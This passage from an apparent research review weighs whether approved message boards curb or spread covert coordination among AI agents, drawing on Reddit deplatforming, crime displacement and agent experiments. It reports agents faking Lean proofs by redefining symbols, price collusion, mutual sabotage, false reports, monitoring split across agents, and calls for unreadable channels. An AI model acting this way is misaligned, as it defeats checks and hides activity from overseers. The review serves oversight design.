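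Some users created dozens of copies of the forum on Reddit, with names like r/fatpeoplehate2, but Reddit closed these before they could attract many people. Others went to Voat, a similar site with hardly any moderation. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, counted 180 posts and other interactions in the corresponding Voat community in the 90 days before the ban and 46,750 in the 90 days after it.

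That increase is small compared with what Reddit had removed, however large it looks on its own. People had posted about 1.2 million times on r/fatpeoplehate between 1 January and its closure on 10 June, or roughly 680,000 times per 90 days, so the return rate on Voat was only about 0.07. This figure is rough because it combines two datasets and leaves out every other destination. Chandrasekharan and colleagues thought the ban had probably not made the internet as a whole less hateful. That view was too pessimistic if most of the missing posts never appeared on another site.

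### Higher return rates in later cases

Two other Reddit communities built their own websites. Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for "involuntarily celibate" men, in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting. For *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) collected each community's posts on Reddit from the 120 days before Reddit acted and its posts on the new site from the 120 days after.

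Parler was a whole social network, popular with the American far right. Amazon stopped hosting it on 11 January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and it stayed offline until 25 February. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used panels of people who had agreed to have their internet use tracked to compare Parler's users with similar people who used other fringe networks, such as Gab and Rumble, but not Parler. The tracking data include people who read without posting, and they cover ten alternative services.

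| Closure | What was counted | Lost | Found elsewhere | Return rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/fatpeoplehate | Posts in 90 days | about 680,000 | about 47,000 | 0.07 |
| r/The_Donald | Posts in 120 days | 2.95 million | 2.67 million | 0.90 |
| r/The_Donald | People who posted | 80,002 | 38,510 | 0.48 |
| r/Incels | Posts in 120 days | 358,000 | 411,000 | 1.15 |
| r/Incels | People who posted | 18,088 | 2,270 | 0.13 |
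| Parler, on computers | Chance of use on a given day | 7.4 points | 10.9 points | 1.47 |
| Parler, on phones | Chance of use on a given day | 17.6 points | 15.9 points | 0.90 |

The two Parler rates may differ less than they appear to, because both estimates have wide margins of error. The net change in fringe use was not statistically significant on either type of device, so the closure seems to have moved nearly all the activity elsewhere.

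When r/Incels was closed, seven in eight of its users disappeared, yet the new site had more posts than the old forum. Users whom the researchers could match by username posted less after the move, but they had been far more active than average before it. A community can therefore lose most of its members in a closure but keep the most committed ones. If the same happened with agents, a developer that counted how many came back would underestimate the remaining traffic.

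The result also depends on the period measured. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' trend lines imply that posting on both new sites restarted at a little under half its level just before the closure, then climbed back to about the old level within four months. A developer that measured the return rate in the first weeks would have got a much more encouraging result. But the recovery of r/The_Donald's successor may owe a lot to the killing of George Floyd in May 2020 and the protests that followed. And r/Incels had been growing fast before its ban. If it had kept growing like that on Reddit, its new site would have had only about two thirds as many posts as the old forum by then.

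Some communities also became more toxic after they moved. Among the matched users from r/The_Donald, the share of toxic posts rose by about 32%, while r/Incels showed no clear change. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) found a similar rise among people who moved to Voat. Among former members of r/GreatAwakening, a QAnon forum that Reddit banned in 2018, the share of toxic messages rose from 21% to 30%. At those rates, the ban reduces the number of toxic messages only if the group posts less than 70% as many messages on Voat as it did on Reddit. For r/fatpeoplehate, where the share rose from 29% to 36%, the threshold is about 80%, and the volume of messages on Voat was far below that.

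### Why more people moved in some cases

Monti and colleagues estimate that only 4% of r/fatpeoplehate's users left Reddit altogether and joined Voat, compared with 32% of users of r/GreatAwakening, a QAnon forum. Another 65% of r/fatpeoplehate's users stayed on Reddit and never joined Voat. Monti and colleagues suggest that mocking strangers was a casual pastime for most of them, while the QAnon followers saw their forum as part of who they were. Those who moved kept talking to many of the same people.

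Voat had also changed between the two bans. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) notes that Voat was very small in 2015 and that the first wave of arrivals crashed its servers. By 2018 it had many more users and several QAnon communities. Two bans are too few to show how much of the gap came from users' commitment and how much from having somewhere to go. Moving was even easier for Parler's users because several working alternatives were open on the day it closed.

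Preparation probably helped too. The moderators of r/The_Donald had set up their website months in advance and advertised it at the top of the forum, and the founder of the r/Incels site had discussed a move with other moderators before the ban.

Talk about moving poorly predicts how many people will move. Ahmed had a person classify samples of messages and found that explicit talk of migration fell from 3.8% to 0.6% of the r/fatpeoplehate community's activity on Voat after the ban. The number of these messages rose from about 7 to about 260, but other posts grew much faster.

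All these figures miss some people. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), a dataset of moderation decisions, can track migrants to Voat only if they kept their usernames, so it misses anyone who took a new name, as some of Hansa's sellers may have done. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) notes that many banned users go to less public services such as Telegram, where their activity is harder to track. Both problems make return rates look lower than they are. Counting posts on a new site can instead overstate migration, because some come from newcomers who never used the old one.

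### What crime does after a crackdown

Criminologists have studied the same problem for decades under the name crime displacement. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention measures, which contained 574 separate checks for displacement or its opposite. Crime appeared to move in 26% of those checks.

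In 27% of cases, crime also fell in places or at times that the measure did not cover, which is called *diffusion of benefits*. If better locks on one street prevent ten burglaries and the next street has two fewer as well, the return rate is −0.2. Something similar may have happened on Reddit in 2015. Chandrasekharan and colleagues heard that moderators of other forums tried to avoid attention because they feared their forums would be banned next.

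According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers judged for each check whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, however small the amount, so the 26% is a share of checks and not a return rate. But Guerette and Bowers also found that when crime did move, the increase elsewhere was on average smaller than the reduction achieved, which puts the typical return rate below 1.

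Newer reviews are at least as favourable. The Campbell Collaboration's *Hot spots policing is associated with reductions in crime* (2024) covers 78 tests of concentrating police where crime is highest, and concludes that nearby areas are more likely to benefit than to suffer. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* found that displacement was also uncommon in 43 studies of measures covering larger areas.

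*Disorder policing to reduce crime* (Braga, Schnell and Welsh, 2024) reviewed 59 tests of policing aimed at problems such as vandalism and public drinking. Crime fell overall, and it also fell in surrounding areas. The largest effects came from projects that changed conditions at the places where crime was concentrated. Aggressive enforcement against minor offences had no significant effect. By analogy, repairing impossible tasks and locking down the services where boards appear may work better than punishing the agents that post.

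Most of these studies measure displaced crime near the original place, so they can miss a burglar who takes up fraud. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures* describes two less obvious kinds of displacement. In one study, vehicle theft and robbery rose after households installed anti-burglary devices. After security tightened at the port of Rotterdam, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking by passing on access cards or bypassing checks. Agents could adapt in similar ways. If a developer removed most agents' ability to write to a shared service, the few that still had it might start relaying messages for the rest.

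Diffusion of benefits seems less likely among agents than among people. It depends on people hearing about a crackdown and overestimating its reach, but a new agent usually doesn't know that a board has just closed. A developer could tell it, but the agents in Ozer and Nti's experiment cheated about as often when they expected a human audit as when they didn't.

### Which obstacles would slow agents down

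Moving takes effort for people. EUCPN's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022) gives the example of a burglar who has to arrange transport and get to know another area after homes in the usual neighbourhood are fitted with better locks. Not every offender is determined enough to do that. Joining a new website is much easier, but most r/fatpeoplehate users still did not do it.

People are reluctant to move to a new platform because they are used to the old one and its routines. A new agent has no such attachment to a board it has never seen. But if training has taught it to look for partners, closing any particular board won't remove that habit.

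A second obstacle is the loss of an audience. Reddit's search results and front page steadily brought its communities newcomers, and the number arriving each day fell after the moves, especially for r/Incels. Agents also need enough other agents on a board for it to be useful, even though they don't want fame. A developer can therefore close each new board while it is still nearly empty, as Reddit did with the copies of r/fatpeoplehate, but may have only a few hours to do so because agents can join and post much faster than people.

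Scattered members also have to find one another again. The r/Incels users organised their move in chat groups on Discord, which the ban did not affect. Agents may have no separate channel like this, but they can search in parallel, and agents that run on the same model tend to think of the same places. Suppose one agent leaves a note in one of 200 possible places, and 1,000 others each check one place. About five will find the note if they choose at random, but about 200 will if shared training leads a fifth of them to the place the first agent chose. OpenAI's agents had a new board within days of losing the old one, although the rebuild had erased any message that could have told them where to meet.

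Anyone with a browser could open Voat, but an agent can go only where its sandbox allows, and its run may end before it finds another channel. So return rates for agents could vary even more than those in the table. The rate may be close to zero for agents that share no writable service. For agents with open internet access, it could be as high as it was for Parler's users, who had other networks to move to.

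### Closures that leave something open

Nearly all these studies look at what happens when a channel is removed. They can show how much activity came back, but they seldom measure the effect of offering an approved replacement at the same time. A few cases come closer to measuring that.

After the bans of June 2020, the rest of Reddit remained open, with moderators in every forum. Di Lizia and Shevchenko found that the heaviest users of the banned forums then wrote 5 to 10% more comments elsewhere on the site. For someone who had written 40 of every 100 comments in banned forums, that would mean 3 to 6 extra comments in permitted ones, or a return rate there of about 0.1. The old groups did not re-form. Their members replied to one another more often for about a week, probably to discuss the ban, and then no more than before. Because the permitted forums were already open before the bans,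 these findings show how a closure affects the use of existing alternatives, but not how much difference it would make to open a new one.

*The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) compares two matched groups of users on Gettr, a small network with loose rules. Twitter had banned one group, and the other still had access to Twitter. The main difference was that the banned users were more active on Gettr and more likely to stay. Access to Twitter therefore seems to have reduced use of Gettr, though plenty of people used both. The study covers only verified users, and because Twitter did not ban people at random, the groups may have differed in ways the matching missed.

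Platforms can also restrict a community without closing it. When Reddit *quarantines* a forum, it removes the forum from search results and recommendations and shows visitors a warning, but members can still post. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied r/The_Donald and r/TheRedPill, a misogynist forum, for six months on either side of their quarantines, comparing each with 100 other forums. The number of new users fell by 58% on r/The_Donald and 80% on r/TheRedPill. Posting fell by about half on r/TheRedPill and hardly changed on r/The_Donald, and members of both used as many racist or misogynist words as before. The two communities did not post significantly more on other websites.

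A quarantine thus stopped much of the recruitment without driving members away, and Reddit could still see what they wrote. It also served as a warning to the moderators of r/The_Donald, who then built their separate website and had it ready when Reddit stopped members from posting eight months after the quarantine. Ahmed's data include one forum, r/CringeAnarchy, that Reddit first quarantined and later banned. Activity in the matching Voat community rose from 5 to 30 interactions around the quarantine and from 369 to 2,048 around the ban. The quarantine numbers are too small to prove much, but they fit the idea that a restriction moves fewer people than a closure.

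A developer could treat a hidden board the same way, keeping it readable but making it hard for new agents to find. This might work better on agents than on people, because agents' runs end, so a board has to keep replacing its members. If 50 agents join a day and each stays for two days, the board has about 100 members at any time. If the number joining fell by as much as it did under the two quarantines, the board would have between 20 and 42 members within a couple of days, even if no member left early. Agents already on the board would have some time to set up another, as r/The_Donald's moderators did, but the developer could read their plans.

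## What agents did with message boards they were given

Most of the evidence so far comes from people or from boards that agents improvised. A few developers have given groups of agents an approved board and recorded what happened.

### A hundred agents and a faulty checker

Google DeepMind's experiment with maths problems is the most detailed of these cases. All 100 agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, each in its own isolated computing environment. Their task was to prove 71 conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The conjectures ranged from simple exercises to unsolved problems.

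DeepMind told the agents to collaborate and gave them a public bulletin board, direct messages and a shared library. Whenever the automatic checker accepted a proof, the platform added it to the library for everyone to study. The agents also had a tool for reporting bugs or grievances to the organisers. Their instructions said that the organisers would detect any cheating and give it no credit, but according to The Next Web, only the checker enforced this.

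The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. Then an agent called prover-theta found that the checker blocked four risky Lean commands but let agents redefine symbols. An agent could therefore make a conjecture trivially true by changing what its symbols meant, without changing its text. Within 27 minutes, agents had falsely "solved" the other 34 problems.

The agents solved a problem every 92 seconds on average before the exploit and "solved" one every 48 seconds after it. Someone watching only the pace might not have noticed the exploit. The better clue was that the agents sped up when the remaining problems should have been the harder ones.

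DeepMind's researchers sorted the agents into four groups, as Clark reports:

| Group | Share | Response to the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and cheated |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and objected |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working and never noticed |

Of the 38 agents that noticed the exploit, 24 objected. The 62 agents that didn't notice it could have seen both the false proofs and the warnings, but they were busy with their own proofs until no problems were left.

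### What each channel carried

| Channel | Who could read it | What it carried about the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Shared library | All agents | False proofs, which other agents studied and copied |
| Direct messages | The agents writing to each other | Warnings, and later the exploit too |
| Public board | All agents | Warnings and appeals not to cheat |
| Complaints tool | The organisers, who read it after the run | Bug reports, proposed repairs and demands for disqualification |

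Cheating spread mainly through the library. Agents that went there to learn good technique found false proofs, worked out the trick and copied it into their own notes. Because the platform published only proofs that the checker had accepted, agents could also see that the trick worked and that nobody had punished it. One agent concluded that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". Vaid's agents also cheated far more often when a shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

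Some of the resistance took place in private messages. The agent prover-beta audited the library and wrote to three peers, "I am appalled to inform you that we have been swindled!" It then filed formal reports and stopped proving theorems in protest. Another agent, prover-rho, confirmed that the exploit worked, declined to use it, and warned everyone on the public board.

Neither Clark nor The Next Web describes an agent using private messages to conceal cheating, though DeepMind's researchers found that the exploit later spread through these messages. The agents may have wanted discretion, but an agent explaining a trick to a colleague also has an ordinary reason to write to it directly. Some agents that cheated also told the organisers how to fix the flaw, which would be odd if they were hiding from people. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same mixture in two of Gomez's runs.

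The lack of secrecy is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent could not get credit for a false proof unless the platform published it. The experiment doesn't show whether the agents that cheated would have kept the exploit off the board if they could have collected the credit privately.

It also doesn't show how much covert coordination, if any, the approved channels replaced. DeepMind could presumably count the messages on the channels it provided, but neither account mentions messages sent elsewhere or a comparison group without the board and library. The amount of hidden activity is therefore unknown both with and without the approved channels.

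### What the run means for the two views

The library gives some support to the view that approved channels add to misconduct. Prover-theta found the exploit by itself, but 13 other agents went on to cheat, and at least some of them learned how from the library. The cheating that spread there was in plain view, however, and did not involve hidden coordination.

Those who favour approved channels can point to the 24 objectors. The Next Web argues that cutting off communication would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating. This is probably half right. Prover-theta could have cheated alone, and since nothing stopped one agent from submitting proofs for many problems, it might have submitted false proofs for most of the 34 by itself. But without the library, other agents would have had to find the flaw independently, so fewer would probably have cheated. Isolation might have reduced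 the number of cheating agents much more than the number of false proofs.

Even if the agents were isolated from one another, a method could still pass from one run to later ones. Prover-theta saved the exploit in its own memory for future runs. If the developer lets those notes carry over, a later agent could start with the method even if it never had contact with another agent.

One advantage of an approved board over the hidden boards at OpenAI is that honest agents are on it from the start. OpenAI's board mostly attracted agents already looking for a way to cheat, which Anderson thinks may explain the lack of evidence that any of them reported it. At DeepMind, the exploit could reach more agents who might object to it as well as more who might cheat.

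How a group splits between the two could depend heavily on the model and the rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the model most prone to cheating in Gomez's baseline runs. DeepMind also locked each problem to whoever submitted a proof first, so honest agents had fewer problems left to solve as others cheated. One convert wrote, "I need to accelerate my cheating speed now!" Without that race, some converts might have remained honest. But at least one objector guessed that DeepMind had planted the open problems to test its behaviour, and agents may object more readily when they think they are being tested. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so it was probably not a fluke, though the split could differ elsewhere.

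### Collusion and truces among Claude agents

In Anthropic's pricing game of August 2026, described earlier, agents colluded through a private channel and, when they had none, through a public listings board. Every agent paid a wholesale price of 10. The first agent to propose cooperation wrote in round 1 that a price war "just burns everyone's margin".

A public price list lets an overseer check prices, but it can also help sellers collude by showing them when one of them undercuts the rest. Suppose four sellers of the same product, which costs each of them 10 per unit, charge 14 and share 100 customers equally. Each earns 25 × 4 = 100. A seller that cuts its price to 13.99 could win every customer and earn 399, but only until the others notice and follow. If they can see the cut at once, the seller gains little from making it.

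However, agents may match prices without communicating. Anthropic warns that agents running on the same model often make the same choice without consulting one another. In an early version of another experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a code branch the same name. An experimenter could test how much the listings board contributed by hiding rivals' prices or mixing agents from several developers. If identical agents still charged identical prices without seeing the list, removing channels would not solve the problem.

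Training may matter more than the choice of channel. Anderson notes that Claude formed illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition, and that Anthropic attributed this to particular kinds of training, including training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left these out of Claude Opus 4.8's training.

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents improvised messages for a good purpose. Three agents had four hours to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. They soon assumed someone was sabotaging their work and retaliated, disabling one another's accounts and writing scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs. In many of the runs that ended well, agents left apologies in text files or in the notes attached to code changes, agreed on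 a truce and asked for a human to intervene. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce.

Nobody had set up those files for negotiation, so a strict count of unapproved messages would include the agents' attempts to make peace. This is another reason to weight messages by the harm they do. An approved board might also have let the agents explain their conflicting instructions before the sabotage began, but Anthropic did not compare runs with and without a board.

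Another experiment suggests what can go wrong when agents cannot coordinate. Agents sharing a computer system of limited capacity flooded it with requests, each trying to get its own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, though it expects the result to depend on the agents' instructions and on how willing the model is to collaborate. Preventing such floods of requests would be a good reason to provide a board even if it replaced no hidden messages.

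### Why a group chat did less than a safety lead

DeepMind's whistleblowers failed partly because they could complain about a false proof but not remove it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of organising a team, some of which gave one agent that kind of authority. The study examined why teams of Claude agents often make less safe choices than a single agent running on the same model. Its agents shared a goal and had no rivals.

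In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had it. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents were supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. That budget covers treatment for only 14 patients, so even a perfect program would miss half of the cases, and the agents had to choose which goal to give up.

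Teams sacrificed more patients than single agents did. Each team had a project manager and eight coders, who worked on separate parts of the program and could not message one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 16 to 17 fewer of the 28 patients than a single agent's program did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and no more than about 5 for two less capable models.

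The researchers then changed how the teams worked. In one version, all nine agents shared a group chat, where coders could raise problems and the manager settled disputes. In another, the manager named one coder safety lead, who was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. The manager could also write a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

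| Change to the team | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Extra cases after allowing for testing, discovery and attempted repair |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 3.2 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Document and lead | 31.8 | 12.0 |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 3.9 |

The last column concerns *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. A coder who tests only one part of the program may never see that the whole program misses sick patients, and one who does see it may assume that fixing it is another agent's job. Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it. Once they accounted for these three steps, most of the difference between a single agent and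 a team disappeared.

Attempted repair seems to matter most. The single agent's advantage was still 16.8 points after the researchers controlled for testing and discovery, and fell to 3.9 only when they also controlled for repair. This fits the idea that noticing a problem achieves little unless someone acts on it. The evidence is imperfect because the model that read the transcripts had access to the number of patients each program had missed. It had to support each judgement with a quotation, but it may still have searched more thoroughly for neglect in the runs that went badly.

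The group chat helped somewhat with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, so more capable agents may make better use of one. But it was unreliable across models and in a second task, where agents built a system for recommending news articles. A likely reason is that a chat lets agents mention a fault but doesn't make anyone responsible for looking for one. Requiring coders to escalate safety concerns to the manager did not close the gap on the sepsis task either. That rule depends on someone finding a fault first, and the manager had no tools for editing files.

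Without the document, the safety lead produced uneven results for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1 on the sepsis task and inconsistent results on the news task. The two measures worked best together, probably because the document made coders more cautious and the lead made sure somebody checked the result. In a third set of tasks, which involved writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethical scores of teams running Opus 4.1 above those of a single agent.

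### Someone to read the board and someone to act

Some commercial products now include shared message boards. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes a preview feature of Antigravity, the company's software for programming with AI agents. A group of named agents splits up a task, works in parallel and coordinates on a shared board, while a verifier checks their work. There seem to be no public figures on whether these agents also communicate in other ways.

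Names make it easier to trace a message to its sender. The verifier is useful too, but it checks the agents' work rather than their messages. DeepMind also had an automatic check, and each false proof that passed it became an example for other agents. Someone reading the board and the complaints could have learned of the flaw in the check from what the agents wrote.

The person who starts a group of agents is the obvious one to read their messages, but may not keep up. If ten coding agents wrote as often as those in Y Combinator's Minecraft experiment, they would post about 400 messages an hour. An automated monitor could keep up, but it would need to look at the group as a whole. Anderson describes how hackers got past Anthropic's monitoring by dividing a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents.

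A reader also needs the power to intervene in time. At the average pace of DeepMind's false proofs, freezing submissions ten minutes after 12:15 would have prevented about 21 of the 34. Freezing only the library would have kept new examples out of it and left the board open for warnings.

DeepMind's researchers want agents to be able to resolve disputes and impose gradually stronger penalties themselves. That would be faster than waiting for a person, but Anthropic's agents could lock one another out and often did so to win, and Ye and Steinhardt's agents filed false reports to remove rivals. Giving every agent the power to punish its peers could therefore create a new kind of conflict, while a single lead is easier to supervise.

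The choice of lead also matters. If DeepMind had picked one of its 100 agents at random, it would have had a 14% chance of choosing one that went on to cheat. Being made lead might have changed that agent's behaviour, but a person, or an agent running on a different model, would be less likely to share the group's weaknesses.

Leaving the decision to a vote would be risky, because groups of agents often overlook what only one member knows. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and the facts favouring the right one were split among individual members. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups running other models did so only 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. A lead that can freeze a library on one agent's evidence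 can act before the group is persuaded, but someone must be able to reverse the freeze quickly if the evidence is wrong.

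## Moltbook and private messaging services for agents

The agents on Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents, belonged to thousands of different people, whereas Google DeepMind and Anthropic controlled every agent in their experiments. Within days of the forum's opening in January 2026, news reports described agents calling for encrypted channels that people could not read. If those calls were genuine, they suggest that a visible channel can lead agents to look for hidden ones.

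### A forum that people could only watch

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January. It works much like Reddit, but its rules let only agents post, comment and vote, while people watch. An agent can join only if its user signs it up, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agents Have Their Own Social Network Now*. Most of the agents use OpenClaw, open-source software that runs an agent on its owner's computer. Willison found that Moltbook's installation file has each agent check the site every four hours or more and follow the instructions there.

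Gizmodo reported 37,642 registered agents in Moltbook's first days, and *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reported more than 1.6 million by 5 February. But one person could register any number of agents, and Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz had his agent register a million. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* found that about 17,000 people owned 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. If those agents included Nagli's million, the other owners averaged only about 30 each.

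On 6 June, Moltbook's site listed 206,839 verified agents out of 2,895,874 registered, or about 7%. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia et al., 2026) found a similar number of active agents, about 185,000. Verification links an agent to a person but does not show whether the person or the agent decided what to post.

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 for an undisclosed sum. Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs, and Meta praised their "always-on directory" for connecting agents, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*. An internal post suggested that existing users could stay for now but might lose access later, according to Particle.news' *Meta Acquires Moltbook, the AI‑Agent Social Network, Bringing Founders to Superintelligence Labs*. The site was still running in late 2026. *The Moltbook Observatory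 Archive* (2026), a dataset of the site's activity, shows no visible change in posting around the time of the sale. It also shows that 64.1% of the posts concern cryptocurrency, so little of the activity resembles teamwork.

### The posts that asked for privacy

Some agents wrote that people were watching them and sharing their conversations on other social networks. Gizmodo reported that a few then suggested an end-to-end encrypted platform for agents. One agent claimed to have built one, but the platform's site seemed to be empty.

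Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, looked into the three most widely shared screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two were linked to people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist (Kahn, 2026, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*). One of the apps was ClaudeConnect, a tool for private messages between agents. The post about it was real, but it was an advertisement by an agent that disclosed it worked for the app's creator.

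An owner can also influence what an agent posts about without typing any of it. *Autoreflection* (2026) counted 310 posts and 6,224 comments on 11 days by an account called eudaemon_0. Almost half of the comments came less than five seconds after the previous one, so a person is very unlikely to have written them. But the agent's job was to build its owner a security tool for use between agents, and it posted mostly about whether agents could trust one another, a subject that probably came from its owner's business.

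Kahn offers another explanation for the calls for privacy, that the agents were imitating what they had read. Their training data included science fiction about machines that plot in secret and many online conversations in which people ask to continue in private. The models were also no longer in training, so they could not have learned on Moltbook that secrecy is useful. This explanation seems reasonable for the posts, but it may not apply to agents trained in groups. OpenAI's agents learned in training to look for partners, and they did so afterward.

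Saving tokens (the units of text that a model processes) can also lead agents towards messages that people cannot read. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) describes an agent that proposed replacing English with a system of 256 symbols because English is ambiguous and uses too many tokens. Other agents took up the idea and suggested improvements. Researchers have since collected more than 500 Moltbook posts proposing new languages, either to save tokens or to evade oversight. An overseer who wants readable messages could remove part of the motive by making plain English cheap to send.

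### How much of it people prompted

Wiz found that a person could post as an agent by sending the site a simple web request. Anyone on the internet could also access the database and take over any account or rewrite existing posts. Moltbook secured the database within hours of Wiz's first message on 31 January, but people could still post as agents after that. The site didn't add a puzzle meant to keep people out until later in February, and a person could get past it by having an AI solve it. A person could therefore have written the posts in any of the famous early screenshots.

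Research papers have estimated how many agents people steered, but not how many posts people prompted. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) based its estimate on the timing of posts. An agent that follows OpenClaw's timer should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person might prompt it at any moment. For each of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their average. Li classified agents with a result below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a result above 1 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3% of the agents were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% were unclear.

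However, an agent's posts can be irregularly timed even if nobody prompted it. If nine of the intervals between its posts last four hours and one lasts 44 hours, the coefficient of variation is 1.5. The owner may have switched off the computer during the long interval, or the agent may have checked the site and found nothing worth posting about.

Li's main supporting evidence comes from the shutdown that followed the security breach. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that agents with irregular timing had more attentive owners, but an attentive owner does not necessarily tell the agent what to post.

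*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) gives a much lower estimate, that people steered 15–20% of active posters to some degree. It relies on posting patterns and what the profiles disclosed, so it would miss owners who steered their agents discreetly. We can't convert either estimate into a share of posts without knowing how much each group posted, because activity was very uneven. Li found that four accounts produced 32% of all comments.

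Even an agent that posts at perfectly regular intervals may be doing what its owner wants. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, though some owners give their agents more freedom than others. An owner who writes "you value privacy" there may get a hundred posts about encryption without prompting any of them.

Li also traced six viral phenomena and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Overall, the evidence gives little support to the claim that being watched made Moltbook's agents seek privacy. It does not refute the claim, because nobody ran a similar forum whose agents believed that no one was watching. If those agents asked for encryption just as often, imitation or advertising would be a better explanation than surveillance.

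### What the messaging services were for

Moltbook had private messages, and several other services now offer them. The creator of one, ClaudeConnect, was promoting it on Moltbook by 31 January, three days after the forum launched. Such a tool takes some time to build, so the idea probably predated Moltbook and the forum provided an audience. Another Moltbook account, which appears in HOL's *clawsend*, advertises encrypted mail for agents. Posts about the need for private channels are poor evidence of demand among agents if sellers of those channels wrote them.

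AgentDM seems to have been an independent business. By April 2026 it was on Product Hunt, a site for launching new products. In Product Hunt's *AgentDM*, its founder says that colleagues kept copying questions and answers between their coding agents: "We were playing telephone between two AI agents". The founder does not mention Moltbook. Companies were already working on the same problem in 2025, when Google announced a protocol for communication between agents.

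Agents on AgentDM have names and can exchange direct messages or talk in group channels. AgentDM suggests using the service to collect progress reports from a team, book appointments or tell a customer's purchasing agent that stock is low. It promises not to monitor, filter or scan messages, but it does not advertise end-to-end encryption, so users have to trust that promise.

Other services use encryption to make messages harder for outsiders to read. ClawLink connects agents of different owners once the owners approve. The server that relays their messages has access to who is talking to whom, but not to what they say. OpenClaw's *Reef* is an experimental channel with similar encryption. It is meant to protect owners from leaked secrets and from messages that contain hidden commands, not to help agents escape human observers. By contrast, Product Hunt's *Agent Relay* describes a service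 that keeps a searchable history of agents' conversations.

| Service | Existed by | What it offers | Public sign of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeConnect | January 2026 | Private messages between agents | None |
| AgentDM | April 2026 | Messages that the company promises not to inspect | 1 follower on Product Hunt |
| ClawLink | Undated | Encrypted messages between different owners' agents | None |
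| Reef | Undated | Encrypted messages with a log for each owner | None |
| Agent Relay | Undated | Shared channels with a searchable history | 13 followers on Product Hunt |

Product Hunt followers are a very rough guide to how much a service is used, since a company can use a service without following it there. None of the five services seems to publish how many messages it carries. AgentDM has advertised a limit of 10 million messages a month for its larger accounts, but that doesn't show how many they send.

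Judging by the founders' stated reasons and the dates, the services seem more likely to have been built to attract customers or protect owners than to respond to Moltbook. Moltbook may still have increased demand by giving many owners the idea that their agents could talk to other people's. Finding out would require the services to disclose how many of their users came from Moltbook and when.

### Why honest agents need privacy

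Wiz found 4,060 private conversations in Moltbook's exposed database. Some contained working credentials for other services, including OpenAI keys that anyone could have used at the owner's expense. The senders had assumed the messages were private. *Form Without Function* (2026) warns of a similar problem on the public feed, where any reader can see owners' personal data and agents' credentials.

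Agents can also reveal things that nobody asked for. *Got a Secret?* (2026) describes shared settings in which agents that joined a conversation escalated it by adding details of family and personal history. Encryption would keep those details from outsiders but not from the agent that receives them, so owners also need a check on what their agents send.

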